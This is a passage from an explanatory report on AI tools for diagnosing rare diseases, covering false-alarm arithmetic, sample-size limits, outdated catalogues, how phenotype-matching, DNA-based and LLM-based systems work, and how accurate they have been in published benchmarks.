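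The paper's result for 147 patients whose exomes had been sequenced is more worrying for rare diseases. Their full records came from the Guangzhou hospital that supplied part of the training data. These patients had 109 diseases, compared with 75 in the 4,306 held-out records. From the records alone, RareSeek-R1 diagnosed 31.2% of them correctly. The wider range of diseases may explain the low score, but doctors may also have sequenced the harder cases. The score cannot be due to an unfamiliar hospital or missing notes.

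More examples would help. MINT included the right disease in its top ten 19% of the time when trained on a fifth of the data and 53% when trained on all of it, and the rate was still rising. Hospitals may have useful cases they cannot easily find, because the codes in their records often do not identify the disease. *MIMIC-RD* (2026), a test based on real clinical notes, reports that more than half of Orphanet's disease codes have no direct match in ICD, the standard coding system. Its developers had to extract disease names from the notes and ask four medical students to check them.

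### Accurate tests and false alarms

When a disease is rare, even an accurate test can be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Suppose a tool detects 99% of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of those who don't (its specificity). A screening programme uses it on a million people to look for a disease that affects 1 in 50,000. Twenty of them have the disease, and the tool will probably find all or nearly all of them. It will also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,980, or about 10,000 people, so only about 1 in 500 of the people it flags will have the disease.

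The same tool is much more useful in a specialist clinic where 1 patient in 50 has the disease, because referring doctors have already filtered out most people without it. Among 1,000 patients there, the tool gives about 20 true alarms and 10 false ones, so about 67% of alarms are true. Results from a referral clinic are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if family doctors used the tool on everyone with a headache.

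The tool would need a specificity of about 99.998% for half of its alarms in the million-person programme to be true. Another option is to screen for many diseases at once, which raises the base rate, the share of people tested who have a disease the tool looks for. American newborn screening found 34 affected babies per 10,000 between 2015 and 2017 across all screened disorders, according to *The History of and Advances in Newborn Screening*. At that base rate, about a quarter of the tool's alarms would be true, although someone would still have to work out which disorder each baby had.

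Further testing helps more. If everyone with an alarm in the million-person programme took a second, equally accurate test that made its mistakes on different people, about 16% of the remaining alarms would be true. A third such test would raise the figure to 95%. Asking the same LLM again would help much less, because it would tend to repeat its mistake. Measuring the sugar in Amina's spinal fluid is a better second test because it does not depend on the LLM's reasoning. False alarms are therefore tolerable if a cheap, safe test follows, but dangerous if patients go straight to treatment.

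Tests on patients who all have a rare disease cannot show how common false alarms would be. Yang and colleagues tested RareSeek-R1 on such patients, so it is unclear how often the system would suggest a rare disease for someone with a common one. They list among its limitations that it has no explicit mechanism for excluding common diseases.

Nobody can do this arithmetic for a poorly characterised disease. Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires another way to establish who has the disease, and the base rate requires a count of patients. Even clearly defined rare diseases often lack that count. Ardigò, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the depth of the knowledge gap*, sorted 5,257 rare diseases other than cancers by how much research existed on each. Half of them (2,634) had publications but no clinical trials, and 912 of those had unknown prevalence.

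### Too few patients to demonstrate safety

The rule of dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases, which limits what Utah's staged reviews can show, follows from the probability of a perfect run. If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it gets *n* independent cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, roughly the highest error rate still plausible after a perfect run. This bound is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

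Suppose a disease has 60 published patients and an AI system diagnoses all of them correctly. Its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, or nearly 8% if it had made one mistake. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 patients without a mistake, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Many diseases will not have 300 patients on whom to test an AI system for decades, if ever. Ardigò and colleagues found 2,634 diseases with publications but no trials. The median disease had 54 papers, and a quarter had seven or fewer. If seven papers described one patient each and the system got all seven right, its true error rate could still be as high as 35%. Current test collections also have few patients per disease, with averages ranging from 1 to 8.5 in those that Nguyen and colleagues examined.

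The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and new to the system. Patients from one family are not independent, and published patients may be more typical or better documented than those a clinic sees. The published cases may also have been in an LLM's training data. Nguyen and colleagues judged 18 of the 19 results they pooled to be at high risk of this leakage. If all 60 published patients were in the training data, a perfect score on them could reflect memorization, and the 5% bound would not apply to the next patient.

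When each disease has few patients, pooling them across diseases can show that a system's average error rate is low, but that average applies to each disease only if the system is about equally reliable on all of them. Suppose a system makes no mistakes on 3,000 patients, ten from each of 300 diseases. Its average error rate on similar patients is then probably below 0.1%, but the ten results for any one disease would still be consistent with an error rate of 26% for that disease.

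MINT and RareSeek-R1 suggest that this assumption is often false. MINT's accuracy depended heavily on whether a disease was in its training data. In the held-out hospital records, RareSeek-R1 was right in more than 80% of rare tumour cases but only 28.6% of rare immune disease cases. A model could also have high average accuracy across patients while failing completely on most diseases, because 149 diseases account for about 80% of the patients in the main prevalence study.

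Pooling is more reasonable for mistakes that have little to do with the disease. If a system confuses units in blood results or overlooks the word "no" in a doctor's notes, a few thousand mixed cases should expose the fault. Testers can also keep whole diseases out of the training data, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, and treat each disease as one trial. If a system succeeded on one patient from each of 300 such diseases, its error rate on other unfamiliar diseases of the same kind would probably be below 1%. That estimate may not apply to the diseases that most lack specialists, because a disease needs documented patients to be included in the test, and these diseases may have hardly any.

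### Knowledge that goes out of date

Researchers describe about 260 to 280 new rare genetic diseases a year, according to a figure that is still cited. It matches the counts in *International Cooperation to Enable the Diagnosis of All Rare Genetic Diseases* (Boycott, Rath and colleagues, 2017), which for 2012 to 2015 average 259 a year in OMIM, an American catalogue of genetic diseases, and 281 a year in Orphanet. About 40% of the new diseases were caused by genes that doctors already associated with a different disease. The rate in OMIM seems to have changed little since. *Phenotyping patients to characterize disorders and establish disease genes* (2026), by OMIM's scientific director, Hamosh, gives about 250 a year.

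Gene discovery has slowed more in some fields than in others. *RetiGene, a comprehensive gene atlas for inherited retinal diseases* reports that researchers found about 26 new genes for inherited eye diseases a year in the 2010s but only six in 2024. *Advancing Risk Gene Discovery Across the Allele Frequency Spectrum* describes a broader slowdown and attributes it to the limits of current methods, with many causes still to find. How quickly an AI system goes out of date therefore depends partly on the diseases it covers.

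At the rate OMIM adds diseases, an LLM whose training data ended two years ago lacks about 500 of them, or 6–7% of the 7,664 single-gene diseases OMIM listed in November 2025. The share of patients affected is probably much smaller, because newly discovered diseases are increasingly ultra-rare, sometimes with only one known patient (*Exome/Genome Sequencing in Undiagnosed Syndromes*).

Missing a revision to existing knowledge may cause more trouble than missing a new entry, because it can lead a system to reject the right answer. Hamosh gives the example of the gene *FLVCR1*, which doctors had linked to a disease of the retina and nerves. In 2024, Calame and colleagues reported 30 patients from 23 families in whom variants in the same gene caused profound developmental delay, brain malformations and early death. An LLM trained before that report might dismiss such a variant in a severely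 disabled baby because the baby's symptoms don't match the retinal and nerve disease described in its training data. According to Hamosh, about 30% of disease genes cause more than one disorder. Laboratories also change their classifications of individual variants, especially those of uncertain significance.

Software is better placed to solve this problem than the other four. A geneticist cannot memorise five new diseases a week, and expert references also lag. GeneReviews, a standard collection of about 950 expert-written articles, updates each one every four or five years, or sooner if needed. With retrieval, developers can replace the disease database without retraining the LLM. Somebody still has to maintain that database, and Yang and colleagues concede that theirs does not fully cover newly described diseases. An update can also introduce new errors, so evidence about the old version's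 safety is less reliable for the new one.

### Diseases missing from every catalogue

Many diseases are probably still undescribed. *Strategies to Uplift Novel Mendelian Gene Discovery for Improved Clinical Outcomes* cites a rough forecast that more than 6,000 single-gene conditions remain undiscovered. Among rare genetic diseases already described, Boycott and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about half had no known cause.

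If Amina had an undescribed disease, a system that ranks known diseases would have to put a wrong one first unless it could decline to answer. The answer might look convincing because many diseases cause both seizures and unsteadiness. Tests that include only patients with an established diagnosis miss this kind of error. Suppose a fifth of a clinic's patients have undescribed diseases, and a system correctly diagnoses 60% of the others. Its accuracy across the whole clinic would be 48%, and it could give every patient with an undescribed disease a wrong diagnosis.

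Researchers cannot establish a new disease from one patient's file. They first need other patients with similar features and suspicious variants in the same gene. Hamosh also asks for evidence that affected relatives carry the variant and unaffected relatives usually do not. A variant found in the child but in neither parent is not enough by itself. She also wants photographs, scans and an account of each patient's life, because very premature birth or a severe infection can cause problems that have nothing to do with the gene. Experiments on cells or animals become essential if the symptoms are common ones, such as developmental delay.

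Software already helps people search for other patients. GeneMatcher connects clinicians and researchers who are interested in the same gene. By April 2026 it had received 111,100 submissions from 19,409 people, and Hamosh credits it with a role in reports of more than 830 new disease genes. An LLM might help by suggesting a gene to submit, but it could not confirm the disease until somebody found more patients. The only other patient might live in a country that does little sequencing.

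Experts do not always agree on whether a disease is new. Boycott and colleagues found that OMIM was more likely than Orphanet to classify a report as a wider form of a known disease. An AI system's answer could therefore be right according to one catalogue and wrong according to the other. The problem is worse for poorly characterised diseases. Chronic fatigue syndrome is listed in medical catalogues, but it has no definitive diagnostic test.

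### Doctors have seen few of these patients too

Most of these arguments apply equally to human specialists, which is the strongest objection to them. A geneticist may never have met a patient with Amina's disease, and nobody has measured the geneticist's error rate on 300 similar children. Specialists diagnose unfamiliar diseases by searching the literature and reasoning from what they find, and software can search far more papers.

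The evidence for this objection is fairly good when the disease is well described. Retrieval gave the original LLM behind MINT only a small gain on unseen diseases, from 11.3% to 13.8%, but it helped RareSeek-R1 more. Yang and colleagues built a searchable database that links variants, genes, phenotypes and diseases. On 5,213 standardised cases with only phenotype information, the database raised the share of correct first answers from 21.0% to 41.4%. When the system also received the patients' variants, the database raised the share from 55.0% to 73.4%. With full hospital records but no variants, it raised the share only from 31.2% to 33.2%, so the benefit of retrieval depends on the kind of input.

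Yang and colleagues also compared RareSeek-R1 with nine doctors on 110 records covering 12 neurological and metabolic diseases. The three most senior doctors averaged 57.6% accuracy, and RareSeek-R1 with its database reached 58.2%. The doctors were at an unusual disadvantage because they could not use references or other tools. Still, these results give little reason to think that doctors have a large advantage just because they are human.

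Patients also accept pooled evidence about doctors. A geneticist has studied and been tested on only a small fraction of all rare diseases, and patients trust the geneticist's general skill to carry over to the rest. That trust seems more reasonable for a person who can examine the patient again or call a colleague than for a system like MINT, whose accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar diseases. If every hospital used the same model, it could also repeat the same mistake in all of them, whereas a second geneticist might catch the first one's error.

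Searching the whole literature is also less of an advantage when the literature is small. If a disease has only seven papers, a doctor could read them all in an afternoon. Software can still help by telling Amina's paediatrician which seven papers to read, but only if the disease is already in its database.

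## How does an AI system diagnose a rare disease?

Most diagnostic software for rare diseases compares a patient with a catalogue of known diseases. Older programs use standardised lists of findings and fairly simple arithmetic. Newer systems give the doctor's notes to an LLM, and some let the LLM search databases and check its own suggestions. Narrower tools analyse only a photograph of the patient's face or the likely effect of a genetic variant.

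### Matching coded findings

Phenotype matching starts when a person or another program translates the patient's findings into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). The HPO had 14,813 terms in 2019 (Robinson, Ravanmehr and colleagues, 2020, *Interpretable Clinical Genomics with a Likelihood Ratio Paradigm*), and curators have added more since. The terms form a hierarchy in which "polar cataract" sits under "cataract", which sits under "abnormality of the lens".

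Curators use the same terms to write a profile of each disease. By late 2023 they had profiled more than 8,100 rare diseases (Gargano, Matentzoglu and colleagues, 2023, *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024*). Each profile lists the findings doctors have reported and, where published data are available, how often each occurs. Some frequencies are based on very few people. For example, the profile of Meckel syndrome type 7 records a particular heart defect in two of seven patients.

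A program that merely counted shared findings would do badly, because so many diseases share the common ones. Matching programs therefore give each term *t* a weight, called its information content:

IC(*t*) = −ln *p*(*t*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the share of diseases in the catalogue whose profiles include the term or a more specific term beneath it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the catalogue has 8,000 diseases and 2,000 of them list seizures. Seizures then score −ln(0.25), or about 1.4. If only eight diseases list low sugar in the spinal fluid, that finding scores −ln(0.001), or about 6.9. The spinal fluid result would therefore narrow the search for Amina's disease much more than seizures would.

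A patient's record and a disease profile often use different terms for nearly the same thing. The usual solution is a method that Resnik introduced in 1995 and Robinson explains in *Bioontologies*. It scores a pair of terms by the information content of the most specific ancestor they share. If a patient has a zonular cataract and the profile lists a polar cataract, the match gets the score for "cataract", which would be 3.0 if 400 of the 8,000 diseases involved some kind of cataract.

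*Clinical Diagnostics in Human Genetics with Semantic Similarity Searches in Ontologies* (Köhler, Schulz and colleagues, 2009) applied this idea to diagnosis in a program called Phenomizer. The program scores each of the patient's findings by its best match in a disease's profile, then averages the scores. If a patient has only seizures and low spinal fluid sugar, a disease that lists both would score about 4.1, while one that lists seizures but nothing related to the other finding would score 0.7. Diseases with long profiles can match well by chance, so Phenomizer also calculates how often random findings would match equally well. It ranks diseases by that probability, as *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases* explains.

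The result depends heavily on who recorded the findings. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a general practitioner who notes reduced vision where an ophthalmologist would see a Y-shaped cataract. The general term shares only a distant ancestor with the right entry in the profile, so the match scores much lower. Published tests tend to use better records than an ordinary clinic could supply. In Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, experts coded each case by hand with an average of 16 terms, and a clinician checked every one.

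### Adding evidence from DNA

Exomiser, a free program that the UK's Genomic Medicine Service uses, combines phenotype matching with evidence from the patient's variants. *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* (Cipriani, Pontikos and colleagues, 2020) describes how version 12 worked and tests it on the exomes of 134 people with inherited retinal disease.

Exomiser first discards variants that are too common to cause a rare disease, are unlikely to affect a protein, or do not fit a plausible pattern of inheritance. An average of 474 variants in 358 genes remained per patient. Exomiser then scores each remaining variant from 0 to 1 by multiplying its rarity by its predicted harm. Rarity is 1 for a variant that is absent from reference databases, about 0.77 for one with a frequency of 1%, and 0 for anything above 2%. Other programs predict the harm, but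 variants that cut a protein short automatically get the maximum harm score.

Exomiser then gives each gene a phenotype score. It compares the patient's HPO terms with the human diseases the gene causes, with the traits of mice and zebrafish that have a faulty version of the gene, and with diseases caused by genes whose proteins interact with the gene's protein, and keeps the best match. A statistical model, trained on 10,000 disease-causing variants and 10,000 harmless ones, combines the phenotype score with the variant score. In one patient with Usher syndrome, which damages hearing and sight, a variant score of 0.924 and a phenotype score of 0.780 produced a combined score of 0.965.

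Exomiser relied heavily on phenotype. It ranked the right variant first in 74% of patients when it had their HPO terms and in only 3% when it did not. But a consultant had already diagnosed each patient with a type of retinal disease, and three ophthalmologists had written a standard list of one to six HPO terms for each type. Exomiser therefore found the gene after an eye specialist had done much of the diagnosis.

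The animal and protein data can partly make up for an outdated catalogue. One patient had a variant in *DHX38*, a gene that causes an eye disease not yet in Exomiser's database. Exomiser still ranked the variant seventh, because an interacting gene causes a disease with some similar features. Other errors were harder to recover from. In two patients, the sequencing software had misread how many copies of the gene carried the variant, so Exomiser discarded the correct variant before scoring it. A third patient's variant fell to 39th place because this patient had two faulty copies of the gene and one catalogue listed the disease as needing only one, although Orphanet already recorded both forms.

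### Turning matches into a probability

A ranking program puts some disease first for every patient, so a high rank alone is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. Robinson and colleagues designed LIRICAL to estimate how likely each suggested diagnosis is to be right. It treats every finding as a diagnostic test and calculates a likelihood ratio (LR), which is the probability of the finding in people with the disease divided by its probability in people without it. A ratio above 1 makes the disease more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely.

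The first probability comes from the disease's profile, and the second is the average frequency of the finding across all the other diseases in the catalogue. LIRICAL multiplies the ratios together and combines the result with *p*, the probability of the disease before anyone considered the findings:

Probability afterwards = *p* × LR ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* × LR)

Suppose Amina has three findings, with these invented frequencies:

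| Finding | With the transporter deficiency | Average across other diseases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks of unsteadiness** | 40% | 0.2% | 200 |
| **Seizures that resist medicines** | 80% | 1.6% | 50 |
| **A squint** | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |

The combined ratio is 200 × 50 × 0.5, or 5,000. If all 8,000 diseases are equally likely at the start, *p* is 1 in 8,000, and the three findings together raise the probability to about 38%. That makes the disease a serious possibility, but a doctor could not responsibly start the high-fat diet on that basis.

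DNA evidence can greatly change the probability of a diagnosis. LIRICAL gives a ratio of 1,000 to a variant that ClinVar, a public database, lists as disease-causing, which would raise the probability from 38% to 99.8%. Amina's variant would count for less because nobody has reported it before. Absent findings also matter. In one of Robinson and colleagues' cases, leaving out that the patient lacked one particular finding cut the probability of the right diagnosis from 92.4% to 1.2%.

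These percentages are less exact than they look, because LIRICAL makes three strong assumptions. One is that findings are independent, which they often are not. If nearly everyone with attacks of unsteadiness also had drug-resistant seizures, whatever their disease, the seizures would add almost no information. Their ratio should then be about 1, and Amina's probability about 1%.

LIRICAL also assumes that the patient has one of the genetic diseases in the catalogue. This is reasonable in a genetics clinic but not in a general one. If only 1 in 100 similar children in Amina's town had any such disease, *p* would fall to 1 in 800,000, and the same ratios would give a probability of about 0.6%. The ratios would change too, because LIRICAL compares patients with people who have other rare diseases rather than with the general public. An example in LIRICAL's documentation gives obesity a ratio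 of about 63, although obesity is common and may have nothing to do with the patient's genetic disease.

Finally, the original version gives every disease the same starting probability. *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* (Beckwith, Danis and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension, ClintLR, that lets a clinician raise the starting probability for a group of diseases. If a geneticist suspected a disorder of sugar transport and made those diseases six times as likely, Amina's 38% would become about 79%. A generalist may have no useful suspicion to enter, and a wrong one could move the right disease down the list.

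The calculation also has less data to draw on for poorly documented diseases. When a disease's profile does not give the frequency of a finding, LIRICAL assumes that every patient with the disease has that finding. A disease known from two short case reports can therefore appear to vary less from patient to patient than it does.

### Reading the notes as written

HPO coding discards much of what a doctor writes, but an LLM can use all of it. Someone coding Amina's notes might enter "seizure" and "episodic ataxia" (attacks of unsteadiness) and leave out the two medicines that failed, the order in which her symptoms appeared, and her mother's remark about breakfast.

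Like RareSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues' system, RaDaR, did much worse with coded phenotype terms alone than with full records. At Peking Union Medical College Hospital, its Recall@5 fell from 67% with full records to 35% with phenotype terms. At two other Chinese hospitals, it fell by 44 and 29 percentage points. Some of this loss may come from mistakes in the coding. Full records may also inflate the LLM's score. The researchers cut each record just before the first mention of the diagnosis, but doctors may already have ordered tests that pointed towards it.

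RaDaR has 32 billion parameters, which is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers without sending records elsewhere. Its developers fine-tuned an existing open model on 49,170 real cases from published reports and 104,666 synthetic ones. The real cases were concentrated in better-known diseases and covered only 3.5% of ultra-rare diseases.

To make a synthetic case, the developers' software started with Orphanet's list of findings for a disease. It picked up to three frequent findings as the core of the case and added others at random, weighted by how often they occur. To make the case messier, it then replaced some findings with vaguer terms, swapped in a few from similar diseases and sometimes dropped part of the list. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the resulting findings into a story without being given the diagnosis, so that it would not write a textbook description. In a second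 round, it received the diagnosis and corrected anything implausible.

DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, then wrote out the reasoning from each case to its diagnosis. If it got the diagnosis wrong, the researchers gave it the answer and had it try again. They trained RaDaR on both kinds of explanation, so RaDaR learned partly from reasoning written with the answer already supplied. Such examples may prepare it better for justifying a diagnosis than for finding one. In a final stage, RaDaR attempted some cases several times, and the developers trained it to prefer the reasoning that had led to correct answers.

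Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the synthetic cases on a smaller model with 14 billion parameters. For diseases with no real training cases, adding synthetic ones raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. A model trained only on synthetic cases (39.1%) did about as well as one trained only on real cases (37.6%). It also improved somewhat on diseases for which the developers could not make synthetic cases, whereas fine-tuning had made MINT worse on unfamiliar diseases.

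This is a real gain, but a synthetic case cannot contain a finding that nobody has recorded. If Orphanet's profile comes from two patients, 30 synthetic cases mostly rearrange what doctors saw in those two. Accuracy rose steadily, but with diminishing returns, as the researchers went from 1 to 30 cases per disease. The curve they fitted implies that each doubling of the number of cases raised accuracy by only about 6% of its previous value. Even with the synthetic cases, two-thirds of ultra-rare diseases had no training example.

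### Searching and checking with an agentic system

An agentic system can look up medical information instead of relying on what an LLM learned in training. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, in which a central LLM plans the work, stores the results in a memory bank and makes the final ranking of possible diagnoses. Six specialised components, with more than 40 tools between them, connect the LLM to medical papers, guidelines, disease databases and past cases.

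DeepRare accepts free text, HPO terms, a file of variants, or any combination of these. With Amina's notes and exome, it would work roughly as follows:

1. One component extracts HPO terms from the notes. Others run phenotype-matching programs and rank her variants.
2. The system searches for relevant papers and for patients with similar findings.
3. The central host combines the results into a tentative list of diseases, and another component converts their names to standard ones.
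4. The host searches again for evidence for and against each disease on the list. It might find that the transporter deficiency explains why Amina improves after eating.
5. If no disease passes this check, the system returns to the earlier steps, gathers more evidence and tries again.
6. It produces a ranked list, with an explanation of each suggestion and links to the sources.

The self-check in steps 4 and 5 is better than asking the LLM the same question twice because each round can bring in new evidence, but the same LLM still evaluates that evidence. A mistake in step 1 can also cause errors in all the later steps. When Chen and colleagues tested DeepRare on hospital records, it performed worse than RaDaR, which they attributed partly to incorrectly extracted phenotypes and details lost in coding.

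The links make DeepRare's work easier to check. Ten rare-disease specialists examined its explanations in 180 cases and agreed with 95.4% of the evidence it cited. This suggests that DeepRare seldom invents references, as LLMs are known to do, but a system can still cite sound papers in support of the wrong disease. Amina's paediatrician could confirm that the papers exist but might not notice that DeepRare had missed a better diagnosis.

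DeepRare also depends on services that other people run. When Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce it in May 2026, one of its phenotype-matching tools was unavailable, and DeepRare's developers had released only part of the case collection. Each case took 5 to 10 minutes, which hardly matters for one patient but was too slow for a test on more than 10,000.

### Faces and single variants

Some genetic diseases change the shape of the face in ways that an experienced geneticist recognises at once. Face2Gene, an app from the company FDNA, is designed to reproduce this skill. Its neural network was trained on photographs of patients with known diagnoses. It converts a new photograph into a set of measurements, compares them with the patterns learned in training and ranks the syndromes that look most similar. A clinician has to supply a clear photograph and can add the patient's clinical features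 as Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) terms.

Face2Gene detects only a facial resemblance and cannot identify the genetic variant responsible. It is likely to be less reliable for children whose ancestry is uncommon in its training photographs. It would do little to help Amina, because her disease does not cause recognisable facial features.

Facial analysis can still contribute to a diagnosis alongside other evidence. *Integration of EpiSign, facial phenotyping, and likelihood ratio interpretation of clinical abnormalities* describes a patient with a variant in the gene *ARID1B* that neither parent carried. LIRICAL ranked this gene first, with a probability of 96%, based on seven clinical findings and the patient's exome. Geneticists considered this result with facial analysis and a test of chemical marks on the patient's DNA, and reclassified the variant as likely to be harmful.

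Other models estimate how much damage a variant does. popEVE, which researchers at Harvard Medical School and the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona published in 2025, scores missense variants, which swap one building block of a protein for another. It compares versions of the protein from many species, because a position that has hardly changed during evolution is probably important. It then uses variants from large human populations to put the scores for different genes on a common scale. Many earlier models were less reliable at comparing variants in different genes than variants in the same gene. A common scale is especially useful when a child has several suspicious variants and the laboratory cannot test the parents.

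popEVE does not consider the patient's symptoms. It could suggest that Amina's variant probably damages the sugar transporter, but not that this damage causes her seizures. Exomiser's 3% success rate without HPO terms shows how little older predictors achieved alone. Cipriani and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 such programs, in which the median program detected 88% of disease-causing variants but correctly cleared only 65% of harmless ones. Newer models may do much better, but the difference between a damaging variant and a diagnosis remains. Goodfire, an AI company that has published predictions for 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, warns that such predictions "are not diagnoses".

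### What people still have to supply

All these systems start with information that somebody else has collected. A phenotype-matching program would give low sugar in the spinal fluid a weight of 6.9, but someone in Amina's town would first have to perform a lumbar puncture to measure it. Until then, the program could use only her seizures, which have a weight of 1.4, and whatever else the paediatrician had noticed.

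Diagnosis also depends on the quality of the patient's record. When Robinson and colleagues replaced each finding in published cases with a much vaguer one and added two irrelevant findings, the average probability LIRICAL gave to the right disease fell from 67% to 50%. An LLM can handle untidy notes, but it cannot recover an observation that nobody wrote down. Chen and colleagues used records from large specialist hospitals, and 96% of the patients they followed over time had already sought help elsewhere.

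Chen and colleagues also looked at what had changed in those patients' records when RaDaR moved from a wrong answer to a right one between visits. Each new scan or procedure raised the odds of such a correction by 15%, while new symptoms, blood results and treatments had no clear effect. So the system often improved because a doctor had decided to investigate further.

Software such as RaDaR can sometimes suggest a test that doctors have not yet tried. One patient had lived with fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body for 16 years, and sequencing DNA from blood had found nothing. At the first visit, RaDaR proposed a disorder in which the harmful variant is often present only in the affected tissue. The doctors did not think of this disorder until the fourth visit, and DNA from a tissue sample later supported the diagnosis. RaDaR might have saved several months, but the tissue sample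 would still have been needed for sequencing.

The catalogue also limits what the software can find. To be included, a disease needs a usable description but not a known cause. About a third of the 7,623 diseases in LIRICAL's 2019 catalogue had no known gene, and the program could still match their symptoms. *Curation and expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology for systemic autoinflammatory diseases* reports that improving the HPO entries for one group of inflammatory diseases led to better matches. Nearly 2,000 rare diseases are missing from RaDaR's training data because the databases don't list their symptoms, and somebody would have to examine more patients to write those lists.

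## How accurate are these systems when the answer is known?

Researchers test a diagnostic system on patients whose diagnosis doctors have already confirmed, hiding the diagnosis to see where the system ranks it. In recent tests, systems have ranked the right disease first in about 20% to more than 80% of cases. Better software explains part of that range, and the rest comes from the choice of patients, how much information the system had about each one, and how generously the researchers marked its answers.

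### DeepRare's results

DeepRare, the agentic system with more than 40 tools, has had one of the broadest evaluations. Zhao and colleagues, who published the final version in *Nature* in February 2026, collected 6,401 cases of 2,919 diseases from research papers, case registries and hospitals on three continents. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in an average of 57.18% of cases when given only coded phenotype terms. The best of the 15 other methods, the reasoning version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 33.39%.

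Zhao and colleagues calculated that average from seven scores, one for each public collection of cases, so a collection of 40 patients counted as much as one of 1,875. DeepRare scored 70% or more on three of the smaller collections but only 29% on the 1,875 patients, whose records came from a Boston hospital. If every patient counted equally, both systems would score lower, with DeepRare at roughly 46% and Claude at about 28%. DeepRare also got every case right for 1,013 diseases, but the collections had only about two cases per disease on average, so many of those perfect scores must be based on one or two patients.

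Adding exome data raised DeepRare's share of correct first suggestions from 46.8% to 70.6% in 109 patients from a Shanghai hospital. In the final paper, which had 168 such patients, Zhao and colleagues report 69.1% for DeepRare and 55.9% for Exomiser, an older program that combines phenotype matching with variant data. *Agentic AI system may improve rare disease diagnosis* (Solan, 2026) gives a second comparison, with 63.6% for DeepRare and 58% for Exomiser in 162 patients. DeepRare's leads amount to about 22 patients and 9 patients. DeepRare runs Exomiser as one of its tools, so the comparisons measure what the LLM and the other tools add to Exomiser.

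The researchers also compared DeepRare with five rare-disease physicians, each with at least ten years' experience, on 163 cases. According to *AI Tool Sets New Standard in Diagnosing Rare Diseases*, the physicians had the same case information as DeepRare and could use search engines but no AI tools. DeepRare's first suggestion was right in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the physicians, a difference of about 16 cases. When each gave five suggestions, DeepRare included the correct diagnosis in 78.5% of cases and the physicians in 65.6%.

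The DeepRare comparison was fairer than the one between RareSeek-R1 and nine doctors who could not look anything up. But the physicians still had to work from a written description, and could not examine the patient, ask the family another question or order a test. That restriction probably hurts experienced doctors more than it hurts software. DeepRare beat them at one part of their job, naming a disease from findings that somebody else has collected.

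### Older programs against LLMs

In the same month, Reese and colleagues published a much less favourable result for LLMs. They tested seven LLMs and Exomiser on 5,213 published patients with 378 genetic diseases, using coded findings and no DNA data. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, while the best LLM, OpenAI's o1-preview, did so in 23.6%. Exomiser's first ten suggestions included the right disease in 58.5% of cases, compared with 36.8% for o1-preview.

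The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Reese and colleagues tested LLMs working alone, and Zhao and colleagues also found that LLMs did poorly alone. On five public collections, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 25.6% by itself and 54.7% when it ran DeepRare's tools. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar pattern on the Phenopacket Store, the public collection from which Reese and colleagues took their cases. Most LLMs without retrieval scored between 19% and 24% there, while RareSeek-R1 reached 41.4% with its searchable database, compared with 35.5% for Exomiser.

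The 35.5% also understates Exomiser's accuracy in normal use, when it has the patient's DNA. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier test on 4,877 patients from the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British sequencing programme, in which Exomiser ranked the right gene first 82.6% of the time. All of those patients had a confirmed molecular diagnosis, so their DNA was known to contain a genetic cause.

Several of Reese's co-authors develop Exomiser. DeepRare's and RaDaR's developers likewise each ran the tests that their own system won. The results may still be right, but developers know how to get the best from their own software and may run a rival's less skilfully. Nguyen and colleagues found that no outside group had replicated any of the 19 results they pooled.

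### Newer language models

The LLMs in these comparisons are old. The best model Reese and colleagues tested dates from September 2024, and 11 of the 19 results in Nguyen and colleagues' analysis came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Three studies from the summer of 2026 tested newer models.

*RareLens* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 8,567 cases. GPT-5 ranked the right disease first in 57.1% of cases when given the patient's age, sex and written history from the first visit, and in 81.0% after it also received the laboratory and imaging results from the follow-up visit. The researchers' own specialised system scored 65.5% and 88.4% at the same two stages.

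In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) used coded findings from the Phenopacket Store and grouped patients by how common their disease was. The rarer group includes every disease below 1 in 100,000, so it is broader than the ultra-rare category (fewer than 1 in a million).

| Right disease ranked first | Diseases affecting at least 1 in 100,000 | Rarer diseases |
|---|---|---|
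| **Eight small open models** | 7.2–40.6% | 0.7–4.6% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning** | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| **Exomiser, without DNA** | 21.2% | 13.3% |
| **Jiang and colleagues' own phenotype matcher** | 31.4% | 25.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a very large Chinese model, beat Exomiser in both groups, although Exomiser ranked genes while the other systems ranked diseases. DeepSeek returned no usable answer for 90 of the 939 patients with rarer diseases, and these tended to be the harder cases. Counting them as failures would reduce its score from 22.4% to about 20%.

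In another test, a smaller version of the same model did worse than the older programs. *GraphRareBench* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash two to four rather vague findings per case and asked it to rank a fixed list of diseases, typically about 69. The score for each case was 1 divided by the rank of the right disease, so first place earned 1 and second place a half. DeepSeek averaged 0.25, Exomiser 0.32 and LIRICAL 0.50. But the cases were artificial and derived from disease profiles, which probably favoured programs designed to match findings against such profiles.

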